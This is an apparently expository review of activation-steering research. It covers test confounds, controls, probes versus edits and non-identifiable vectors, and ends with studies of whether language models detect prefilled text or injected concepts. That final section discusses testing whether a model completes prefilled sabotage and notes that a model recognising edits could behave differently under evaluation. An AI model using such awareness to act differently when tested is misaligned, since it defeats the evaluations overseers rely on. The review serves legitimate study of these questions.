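A multiple-choice test can make an edit look successful when it has only changed the model's preference for a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues studied this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), using questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They made steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

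Suppose a vector is meant to push answers from "taboo" to "expected", and C originally meant expected. If the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal, the vector should favour A if it controls meaning and C if it controls letters. When the letters were reassigned, such vectors raised the log probability of the old target letter by 3.00 relative to the letter they were meant to push away from, while that of the intended meaning fell by 0.33 relative to its opposite. These figures are averages over four models and three pairs of meanings, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the original letters, the two effects are identical, so an ordinary test could not have told them apart.

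Gao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers. The effect mostly followed the label's place in its series (third for C, Z and 3), not the option's position on the page. But in a Qwen model, the effect in these shuffled tests followed the option's meaning more than its label, and on a different set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning overall.

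The vectors came from the point just before the answer, when the model had already processed the list of options. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the list appeared, had 98 per cent less effect on labels. This suggests that the original vectors encoded the model's preparation to output a particular letter.

A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers can also differ from its effect on free text. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for three behaviours to two Llama-2 models and had language models judge the open-ended answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusals in free text. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats.

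An edit can lower a model's bias score without making its answers less biased. In the bias test BBQ, some questions contain too little information to answer, and the correct reply is "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out that the bias score for these questions depends partly on how often the model gives any other answer. Suppose a model does so for 40 per cent of these questions, and those answers have a bias of 0.5 towards stereotypes. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.20. If an edit reduces the 40 per cent to 20 per cent, the score falls to 0.10, even if the bias of those answers stays at 0.5.

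### Side effects and controls

Stronger steering usually does more damage to the model's output. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction score for every steering method. FLAS degraded less than older methods, but on Gemma-2-2B at T = 4 its fluency fell to about 0.85 out of 2, even as its concept score reached 1.33. This would count as an improvement in a study that reported only whether the concept appeared.

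Even weak steering can have side effects. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. The effect of a small random disturbance would not depend on its sign, so the vectors probably represented other concepts as well as the target. Xenos and colleagues deliberately produced such a mixture by taking about 90 per cent of their training examples from one group of topics. The AxBench score of a vector based on differences between averages fell by 46 per cent, because the vector now pointed largely towards the topic. The score of their own method fell by 12 per cent.

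A study needs controls to separate these possibilities. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026), which tested Llama-3.3-70B, is a good example. On 100 requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as an unkind message, the model asked for clarification 42 times instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 40, then steered the model with that difference on the other half.

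| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

The run at zero strength shows how the model behaves in the same software without the edit. Its rate of 40 per cent is close to the original 42, so the local setup did not cause the changes. Without this run, readers could mistake the rise from 0 to 86 per cent for the effect of adding the vector, which raised the rate from 40 to 86. Testing on held-out requests checks whether the vector works beyond the examples used to make it.

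Jalal-Kamali also ablated the direction at every layer, and ablated a random direction as a control for general disruption. Ablating the original direction reduced requests for clarification from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. With a random direction, the counts were 19 and 23. A random direction in 8,192 dimensions usually overlaps very little with an activation, so ablating it removes almost nothing, which makes this control weaker than it looks. The steering runs had no random control, even though the vector added at a strength of 12 was about as long as a typical activation. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because the effect changed steadily with strength and the answers were fluent at both extremes.

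For a more demanding control, Yang and colleagues shuffle the labels on the training examples and compute a difference of means as usual. The resulting vector comes from the same activations as the real one but has no systematic link to the concept.

### When to edit activations instead of writing a prompt

A prompt is the better first choice for most of the concepts in AxBench. It needs no training examples or access to the model's internals, whereas FLAS needs a separately trained network for each model. A prompt also usually has fewer side effects.

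Activation edits have an advantage over prompts when a developer needs to adjust how strongly a behaviour appears. Jalal-Kamali could set how often a model asked clarifying questions by changing one number, and prompts have no equivalent setting. Yang and colleagues see adjustable strength as the main remaining reason to steer, especially when a developer wants a concept expressed more strongly than a prompt can achieve and can accept some loss of quality.

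Edits are also worth trying when instructions work poorly. Telling Gemma-2-9B to be truthful lowered its score on TruthfulQA, while the edit by Xenos and colleagues raised it. Researchers can also use an edit to test whether a particular direction affects behaviour, which they cannot do with a prompt because it changes many activations at once.

Long conversations are a less convincing reason to use a vector instead of a prompt, though a vector might seem more durable than an early instruction because it acts on every new token. Xenos and colleagues found that, over 20 turns, their steering method eventually matched a system prompt but did not beat it, and other steering methods drifted.

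## Why what can be read and what can be changed differ

Steering along a probe's direction can leave a model's behaviour unchanged even when the probe detects the concept in the activations almost perfectly. Steering can also produce an answer that a readout could not find in the activations. The results can differ because reading tests whether information can be recovered from the activations, while steering tests whether changing them changes the model's behaviour.

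### Presence, effect and normal use

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to stand for French. Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

- Presence: the direction shows whether the text is in French.
- Effect: changing the activation along the direction changes the output.
- Normal use: when the model processes ordinary text, its output depends on this direction.

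In an invented example, an activation has three numbers, h = (a, b, c), and the later layers use them to compute a score for replying in French:

score = 2b + 3c

In ordinary text, a and b are both 1 if the prompt is in French and 0 if it isn't, while c is always 0. A probe can read the language perfectly from a, but changing a doesn't affect the score. Adding 1 to c raises the score by 3, although c plays no part in how the model normally chooses its language. Only b meets all three conditions: a probe can read the language from it, changing it affects the score, and the model normally uses it to choose its language.

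A probe tests whether information is present in a model's activations, while an edit tests whether changing those activations affects the output. To test whether the model normally uses the information, researchers can remove it from the activations that ordinary text produces and see whether the model gets worse at its task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who located a property with a linear probe, removed the probe's directions and measured the change in performance. They found that the properties probes read best were not necessarily the ones that mattered most to the task.

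The removal must be complete and selective. If the activation holds a second copy of the property, removing one copy may change nothing. If the edit also removes other information, performance may fall for an unrelated reason.

### Reading without control

The clearest example of presence without effect concerns a model's uncertainty about its next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

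With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, grouped activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into 20 bins by the entropy of the prediction that followed, then averaged each bin. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high entropy, so the activations contain information about entropy. They then pushed the activations in layers 4 to 20 towards each average in turn. If the curve controlled entropy, the output's entropy should have risen by about as much as the target. As the target rose from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output's entropy changed by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text.

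Editing a related quantity, the surprise of a token, did have an effect. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before it appeared. When G. and Lindsey pushed activations towards the averages for higher surprise, the output's entropy rose by roughly as much as the target did. Models also became less certain after an unexpected token in ordinary runs. Surprise therefore looks like a cause of the model's uncertainty, and the readable entropy curve looks like a by-product. However, the surprise edit covered more layers (0 to 39) than the entropy edit, which may explain some of its larger effect, even though the entropy edit pushed three times as far relative to the distance to its target.

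A failed edit is weaker evidence when researchers edit only one place in the model. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B, like people, takes different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. A direction at layer 18 separated the two situations, even in prompts written by another model. But steering along it on 648 prompts left the median wager unchanged at every strength. The average wager, on a scale of 1 to 1,000 francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered.

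Walsh and Barkett edited only one layer at the last token, so Gemma could still use the distinction at other layers or token positions. Gemma may also barely make the distinction, since it was right only 52 per cent of the time when they asked it directly which situation a prompt described. The direction may therefore track the wording of the prompts instead.

A single probe can also combine features that affect the output with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model labeled statements "True" or "False" and was told to answer wrongly. They ranked sparse autoencoder features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how much a small change in each would shift the model's choice. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give less than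 one.

Ablating the features that appeared in both rankings flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6 per cent, and random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Some of the gap also comes from rarely active features, since ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. When they accounted for activity in choosing the probe's features, the share of flipped answers rose from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent.

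The effective features did not control honesty either. Editing them changed the model's answer on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the answers became no more accurate. The edit pushed the model towards "False" whether or not the statement was true.

### The same concept in different tasks

Whether a readable concept affects the output can depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the prompt never named. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for that language and another at the question's tokens. The table shows their example of a Spanish passage.

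| Task | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The J-lens listed the language about equally often in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer in the first two rows and had little effect in the other two. Sonnet must use the language to continue in Spanish, so it presumably relies on something other than the J-lens vectors at the question. That could be a different representation of Spanish or the passage itself, which the swap did not change and later tokens can still attend to.

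An experiment on line width rules out that second possibility, because the researchers swapped widths at every token position. When Sonnet continued text with line breaks at a regular width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Swapping widths in the forties for widths in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the width, the swap changed "F" to "S".

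The failed swap during line-breaking is unsurprising, since there were hardly any number vectors to exchange. But the line breaks show that the model represented the width in some form that the J-lens didn't read and the swap didn't change. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for reports and flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing can bypass it.

### Steering without a readable answer

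In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected steering to fail where the logit lens could not find the answer, but found more cases where steering worked. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them.

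A case counted as steerable if adding the vector produced the right answer more than 10 per cent of the time. It counted as readable if, at some layer, the answer's first token was among the logit lens's top ten predictions on more than 10 per cent of unsteered prompts. The table combines Nadaf's counts for the 72 task-model pairs with examples from the other experiments.

| | The edit changes the output | The edit has little or no effect |
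|---|---|---|
| **The readout finds the information** | 58 of 72 cases; the country in a question about France's capital | 3 of 72 cases; output entropy; the language of a passage while the model continues it |
| **The readout does not find it** | 10 of 72 cases, including capitals with Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 72 cases; line width while the model breaks lines |

The line-width example shows that even the bottom right cell can contain information that the model uses. A case's place in the table also depends on the readout, the edit and the task, so a better readout can move it up a row.

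One of the largest gaps was in naming capitals with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering succeeded 88 per cent of the time but the logit lens found the answer on only 5.6 per cent of prompts. One reason is that the logit lens is used to look for a specific answer, such as "Paris", but the same vector has to work for both France and Japan, so it cannot contain that answer. The vector seems to set the task of naming a capital, and the later layers then find the answer from the country in the prompt. Consistent with this, when Nadaf applied the unembedding matrix to the vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

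The two measures also cover different numbers of tokens. The logit lens covers only the next token, whereas Nadaf counted steering as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five. The 5.6 per cent comes from layer 32, the model's last, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. Even after steering, the capital appeared in the lens's output in at most 7.8 per cent of cases at any layer. The capital would have ranked highly at the last layer if the steered model had been about to write it, so steered answers must usually have begun with some other token.

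Nadaf also trained a stronger decoder, a probe with a hidden layer, which found the answer in five of the ten cases. As Hewitt and Liang recommend, Nadaf compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored 91.2 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for the control and 8.1 per cent for the logit lens.

In three of the five remaining cases, the task is to name the colour of an object. There are so few colours that a probe can usually get the right one into its top ten by chance, and the control probes did at least as well as the real ones, so this test cannot show whether the activations contain the colour. That leaves only two cases in which a fair test with a stronger decoder found nothing. The three cases that could be read but not steered are also inconclusive, because they all come from Mistral models on tasks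 such as spelling words backwards, where another way of making the vector might have worked.

Depth also explains part of the mismatch. Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers, often between 2 and 8, while the lens decoded answers only in late ones. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar order in models that handle several kinds of input. Probes work best where the representation is complete, while steering works best earlier, when the representation is stable but later layers can still change the outcome. A simple formula multiplies the information already encoded by how much later layers can still amplify an edit. It predicted the best steering layer exactly for a Qwen model and within one layer for Phi-4, but it was wrong for MiniCPM, where steering worked best in a late layer.

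### The part of a concept vector that drives reports

Even within one layer, the part of an activation that is easiest to read may not be the part that has the most effect. Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept by taking the activation just before Sonnet answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, which is a sum of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

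They then repeated the test in which Sonnet thinks of a sport or another item and names it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders and 88 per cent for swapping pure J-lens vectors.

This helps explain why an accurate probe can steer badly. A probe is trained to separate the examples, and it can use any part of the activation to do so. If most of a concept's variance is in a part that has little effect on the output, the probe's direction may lie mostly in that part.

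However, the researchers gave all the edits the same length. In a concept vector of length 1, the J-space part, with 6.5 per cent of the variance, has a length of about 0.25, and the remainder has a length of about 0.97. Equalising them makes the J-space part almost four times as large relative to the remainder as it was in the original vector. The result therefore shows which directions have more effect at equal length, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

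The remainder's small effect could also pass through the J-space. If a researcher adds the remainder of the "rugby" vector, later layers might recognise the concept and write the "rugby" J-lens vector into the stream themselves. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edit with a clamp:

h′ = h + V(c₀ − V†h)

As in the swaps, V†h gives the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors in the activation, and c₀ is those amounts in a run without the edit. If the amount of "rugby" was 0.2 in that run and the edit raises it to 1.5, the clamp sets it back to 0.2. The clamp applies at every layer and position, so the concept cannot return to the J-space. With the clamp in place, the remainder had no effect on the answer.

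That result is close to guaranteed for this task because, in the last few layers, a word's J-lens vector nearly matches the vector that produces its logit. Holding the amount of "rugby" constant there keeps its logit almost constant, whichever route the concept took.

A test with an unspoken intermediate step avoids the problem, because the clamp applies to the intermediate but not to the answer. For each intermediate, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space parts of these vectors changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, although these parts held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the remainders worked in 28 per cent of trials without the clamp and 6 per cent with it. This drop is much better evidence that the remainder acts mainly through the J-space.

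### Different vectors with the same effect

Successful steering does not show which concept a vector stands for, because other vectors may work equally well. In the invented example, adding (0, 3, 0) raises the score for French by 6. Adding (5, 3, 0) raises it by the same amount, since a has no effect on the score. So does adding (0, 0, 2), even though it is at right angles to (0, 3, 0).

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for language models. For a small edit, the logits o change approximately linearly:

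o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. But J differs between prompts, so the two vectors are fully interchangeable only if v₀ is in the null space for every prompt, and the proof does not show that such a vector exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including politeness and formality. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vectors and scored the resulting text with classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold they had set for a negligible difference. They also compared steering vectors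 from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but d was only 0.19.

The random vectors were not in the null space, though. In Qwen, adding one changed the logits about as much as the steering had. The texts therefore had similar trait scores even though their token probabilities differed. In a separate test with three sets of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the set that resembled the prompts used to make the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. Nearly opposite vectors could also get similar scores if neither changed the sentiment much.

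These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the proof does, namely that a trait score does not identify a unique vector. Braun and colleagues' results also suggest this, since vectors from different training prompts steered about equally well despite pointing in different directions. An earlier abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists extra requirements, such as sparsity and consistency across layers, that could narrow the choice.

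### One vector with several effects

Conversely, a single direction can produce several behaviours. This conflicts with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations. Hewitt tests two parts of the hypothesis, which Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. One is that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. The other is that a longer vector in the same direction means a stronger version of the concept or more confidence in it.

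Hewitt trained one direction v together with four strengths. Adding v at each strength steered the model towards only one task, which was different for each strength; one of the four was writing with negative sentiment. Increasing the strength therefore changed the behaviour instead of producing more of it. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

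A few neurons are enough to produce this kind of response. Let r(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose that three neurons together compute

r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3)

where x is the steering strength. The result is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. Other neurons could respond only between 4 and 6, and trigger a different behaviour.

One objection is that training produced an unnatural vector, one that exploits quirks of the network and reveals little about how the network represents concepts. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples.

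The reply is convincing about control. A developer who doubles a steering strength cannot assume that the model will show more of the same behaviour, even though Jalal-Kamali found a steady increase in clarifying questions. The reply is less convincing about normal use, because Liu and Chen showed that a vector can steer well through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but his examples show that researchers have to test this for each vector and each range of strengths.

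Comparisons with sparse autoencoders partly support both sides. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether the main components of steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B included the autoencoder feature for the same concept. Trained vectors changed behaviour most but were almost at right angles to those features, as the objection would predict. However, for all four methods, the matching feature was among a vector's top 20 components at most 0.4 per cent of the time, so vectors made without training were hardly more natural by this standard. Wrong feature labels, a known problem with sparse autoencoders, could also explain some of the failures.

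### Judging interpretability by successful edits

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, argue that intervention is a basic goal of interpretability, and propose to judge methods by how well they support it. They treat each method as a translation from activations into named features and back:

z = f(h), z′ = edit(z), h′ = g(z′)

The function f gives a value for each feature, the edit raises one value, and g turns the result into a new activation. A sparse autoencoder already includes g. For the logit lens, Bhalla and colleagues use a pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix as g. They then measure how often the feature's concept appears in the output and how coherent the text remains.

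The experiments covered ten simple concepts, such as coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts on four models. The probes classified every test example correctly, but edits made with them steered the models less well than edits made with the logit lens and the tuned lens. Edits made with the two lenses succeeded about 50 to 60 per cent of the time while the text stayed nearly as coherent as usual. Prompting worked better than any of the edits.

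Measuring success in this way exposes readouts that have no effect on the output. A researcher who assumed that the entropy curve in Llama controlled the model's uncertainty would discover the mistake at once. But the measure also penalises accurate readouts such as this curve, which is still useful for monitoring because it shows how uncertain the model is.

A method can also score highly while explaining the model poorly. Bhalla and colleagues found that edits based on sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to edits based on the lenses, even when both succeeded for the same concept. Success therefore couldn't show which method had found the direction that the model normally uses. The test also favours the lenses, because a logit-lens edit for "coffee" directly makes the token "coffee" more likely, and the researchers checked whether that word appeared. Such an edit could succeed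 even if the model hadn't represented coffee beforehand.

A better test of an explanation is to replace "spider" with "ant" in the activation when the model is asked about the number of legs. The J-lens had already found "spider" in the unedited activation, and the answer changed to 6, which was not part of the edit. A success rate based on edits like this would be better evidence of how a model normally works, though an accurate readout of something the model doesn't use would still score low.

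## Whether models notice that they have been edited

To test whether a model would finish an act of sabotage it had already begun, a developer can write the first steps into the model's turn and let it continue. The model may stop because it objects to sabotage or because it recognises that someone else wrote those steps. In the second case, the test doesn't show what the model would do after taking such steps itself. Steering raises the same problem, because a model that can detect the steering vector could behave differently while the vector is applied.

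### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

A model that disowns a harmful prefill might only be objecting to the content, without noticing that the text was inserted. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore tested prefills on trivial choices, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 such questions and ended up with 1,527 distinct ones. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question for that model only if the model chose the same option every time. They could then test prefills that supported or opposed a known preference.

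They inserted text in three places:

- Reasoning: they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and broke off mid-sentence. Some closed models don't allow this, so the researchers opened a visible block of reasoning in the reply instead.
- Answer: they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the reply, again breaking off mid-sentence.
- Earlier turn: they inserted a complete earlier reply that chose one option, then asked the model for its final answer.

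Detection was measured by asking the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Resistance was measured by checking whether the model's final choice departed from the one the inserted text favoured.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 per cent of the prefills that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written itself. Letting models reason before they answered, or explaining in detail how prefilling works, raised accuracy substantially. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 flagged 95 per cent of altered reasoning. Warning models about prefills in advance also raised detection, but made them disown more of their own text.

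Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did only one of the two, as a percentage of trials.

| Inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Answer | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. They also depended on different cues. The odds that a model resisted a prefill were 6 to 32 times as high when the prefill opposed the model's preference as when it agreed with it, but the effect on detection was much smaller. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it far more often but hardly resisted it more.

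A model can therefore resist a prefill without recognising it as one. It can return to indie games because it prefers them, much as the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested returned to the right answer after a false step. Such resistance can still spoil a test, since the model isn't continuing from the state that the researchers wanted to study.

### Clues in realistic transcripts

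Longer transcripts contain other clues. When the inserted turns showed a model behaving badly, Opus 4.5 classified 88 per cent of the transcripts as not its own. However, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really had behaved that way, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly classify those as not its own.

The models could make this comparison with harmless transcripts, but some of their apparent skill came from artefacts. When the testing software Inspect reloaded messages by GPT-5.2, it added hidden formatting tags. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of who wrote the text, and removing them changed its answers substantially. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

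A more controlled experiment kept the conversation fixed and replaced one of the model's turns with text from a known source other than the model. Of 14 models, Opus 4.6 was best at telling the two versions apart, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replaced turn.

The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 models in the middle of an answer and likewise found that they almost never reported tampering. Every model assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change. Many answers went off course, and others recovered without mentioning the change. When models did remark on something odd, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. A model's failure to report an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit had no effect on it.

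### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

Token probabilities can also differ between a model's own text and other text. G. and Lindsey found that entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, was three to four times lower on text the model had written. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text.

Chat replies and web text differ in many other ways, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on all the replies. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. In a wider comparison, the gap between a model's entropy on its own replies and on other models' replies was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

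The gap seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base version of Llama, without this training, showed no gap. In OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage, the gap first appeared after training on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the gap to text outside that turn.

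Surprise raises entropy, as the edits to Llama's activations showed, and this probably explains part of the gap. G. and Lindsey also measured the effect without editing activations. Let H be the entropy before a token appears, S the surprise of that token and ΔH the change in entropy at the next position. They found approximately

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in every condition tested, but the constant β was near zero for web text and strongly negative in chat format. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.5, β = −0.3 and H = 1 nat. A token with a surprise of 1 nat, as much as expected, lowers the entropy to 0.7 nats. A token with a surprise of 2 nats raises it to 1.2 nats. A prefill made of unlikely tokens can therefore keep the model uncertain, while the model's own tokens make it steadily more certain.

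G. and Lindsey describe the lower entropy as implicit recognition. It could arise without the model representing itself as the author, because the model's own replies consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigned high probability. Still, the result suggests caution when sampling continuations from a prefill, since the model's output distribution may have higher entropy there than after its own text.

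### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Activation edits don't appear in the text, so a model that reports one before it affects the output must be relying on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this in Claude models with concept injection, which adds a known concept's vector to a model's activations. Lindsey made the vectors from "Tell me about" prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues did. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

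Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's report is true.
- Grounding: the report would change if the internal state changed.
- Internality: the state influences the report directly, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: before reporting the state, the model represents something about it, such as that it is unusual.

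The yes-or-no question is meant to give indirect evidence of the last condition. A vector for "ocean" makes the model more likely to write about the ocean, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was made at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Injecting the same vectors didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

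The model might have said "yes" only because that answer let it talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey asked it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about the concept after either answer. The success rate was still 18 per cent.

This ability is fragile. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made it talk about the concept instead of answering the question. Detection also depended heavily on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. Ordinary steering experiments include no such question, so a model in one is probably even less likely to report the vector.

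### Remembering an intention to disown a prefill

Lindsey also used injection to study how models recognise a prefill. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind and prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test with the "bread" vector added to the activations at the earlier sentence. The model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting a random word's vector didn't have this effect, nor did injecting the "bread" vector after the prefill. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activations to check what it had intended to say.

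The vector may instead have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, so that the word looked like a sensible reply. Lindsey found that the model could still copy the sentence exactly, so the edit hadn't overwritten the words, but it could still have changed how the model represented their meaning.

G. and Lindsey found similar evidence in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and explain why the food was interesting, then started its answer with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported that the start of its answer had been prefilled. They then replaced the cached results for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 1 per cent in four of the five topics tested, and to 16 per cent in the fifth. The opposite edit, which made the stored request conflict with an answer the model had freely chosen,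 could produce false reports of a prefill in all eight topics tested.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had processed the whole answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the request with the answer only when it gives the verdict. This comparison is separate from the entropy effect, because the part of the edit along the directions for entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, and the rest of the edit reproduced the full effect.

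### Signals that fade before the output

Some models may carry signs of an injection that don't show in their answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They added a concept's vector in the middle layers while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, and kept the resulting key-value cache. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the cached activations were the only remaining evidence of it.

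When the researchers described the experiment plainly, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When they added a document arguing that models can introspect and explaining how earlier activations could reach later tokens, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on average.

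The conference abstract of *Latent Introspection* attributes the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms". Later results make it unlikely that the document helped because it was accurate. It helped at least as much when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. A vague prompt, which asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, worked well without the document and best with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document made the model say "yes" almost regardless of whether anything had been injected, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 75 to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

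The logit lens showed a stronger signal inside the Qwen model than in its answers. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including training that discourages models from claiming to have internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives some support to this idea. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary of the paper, ablating directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

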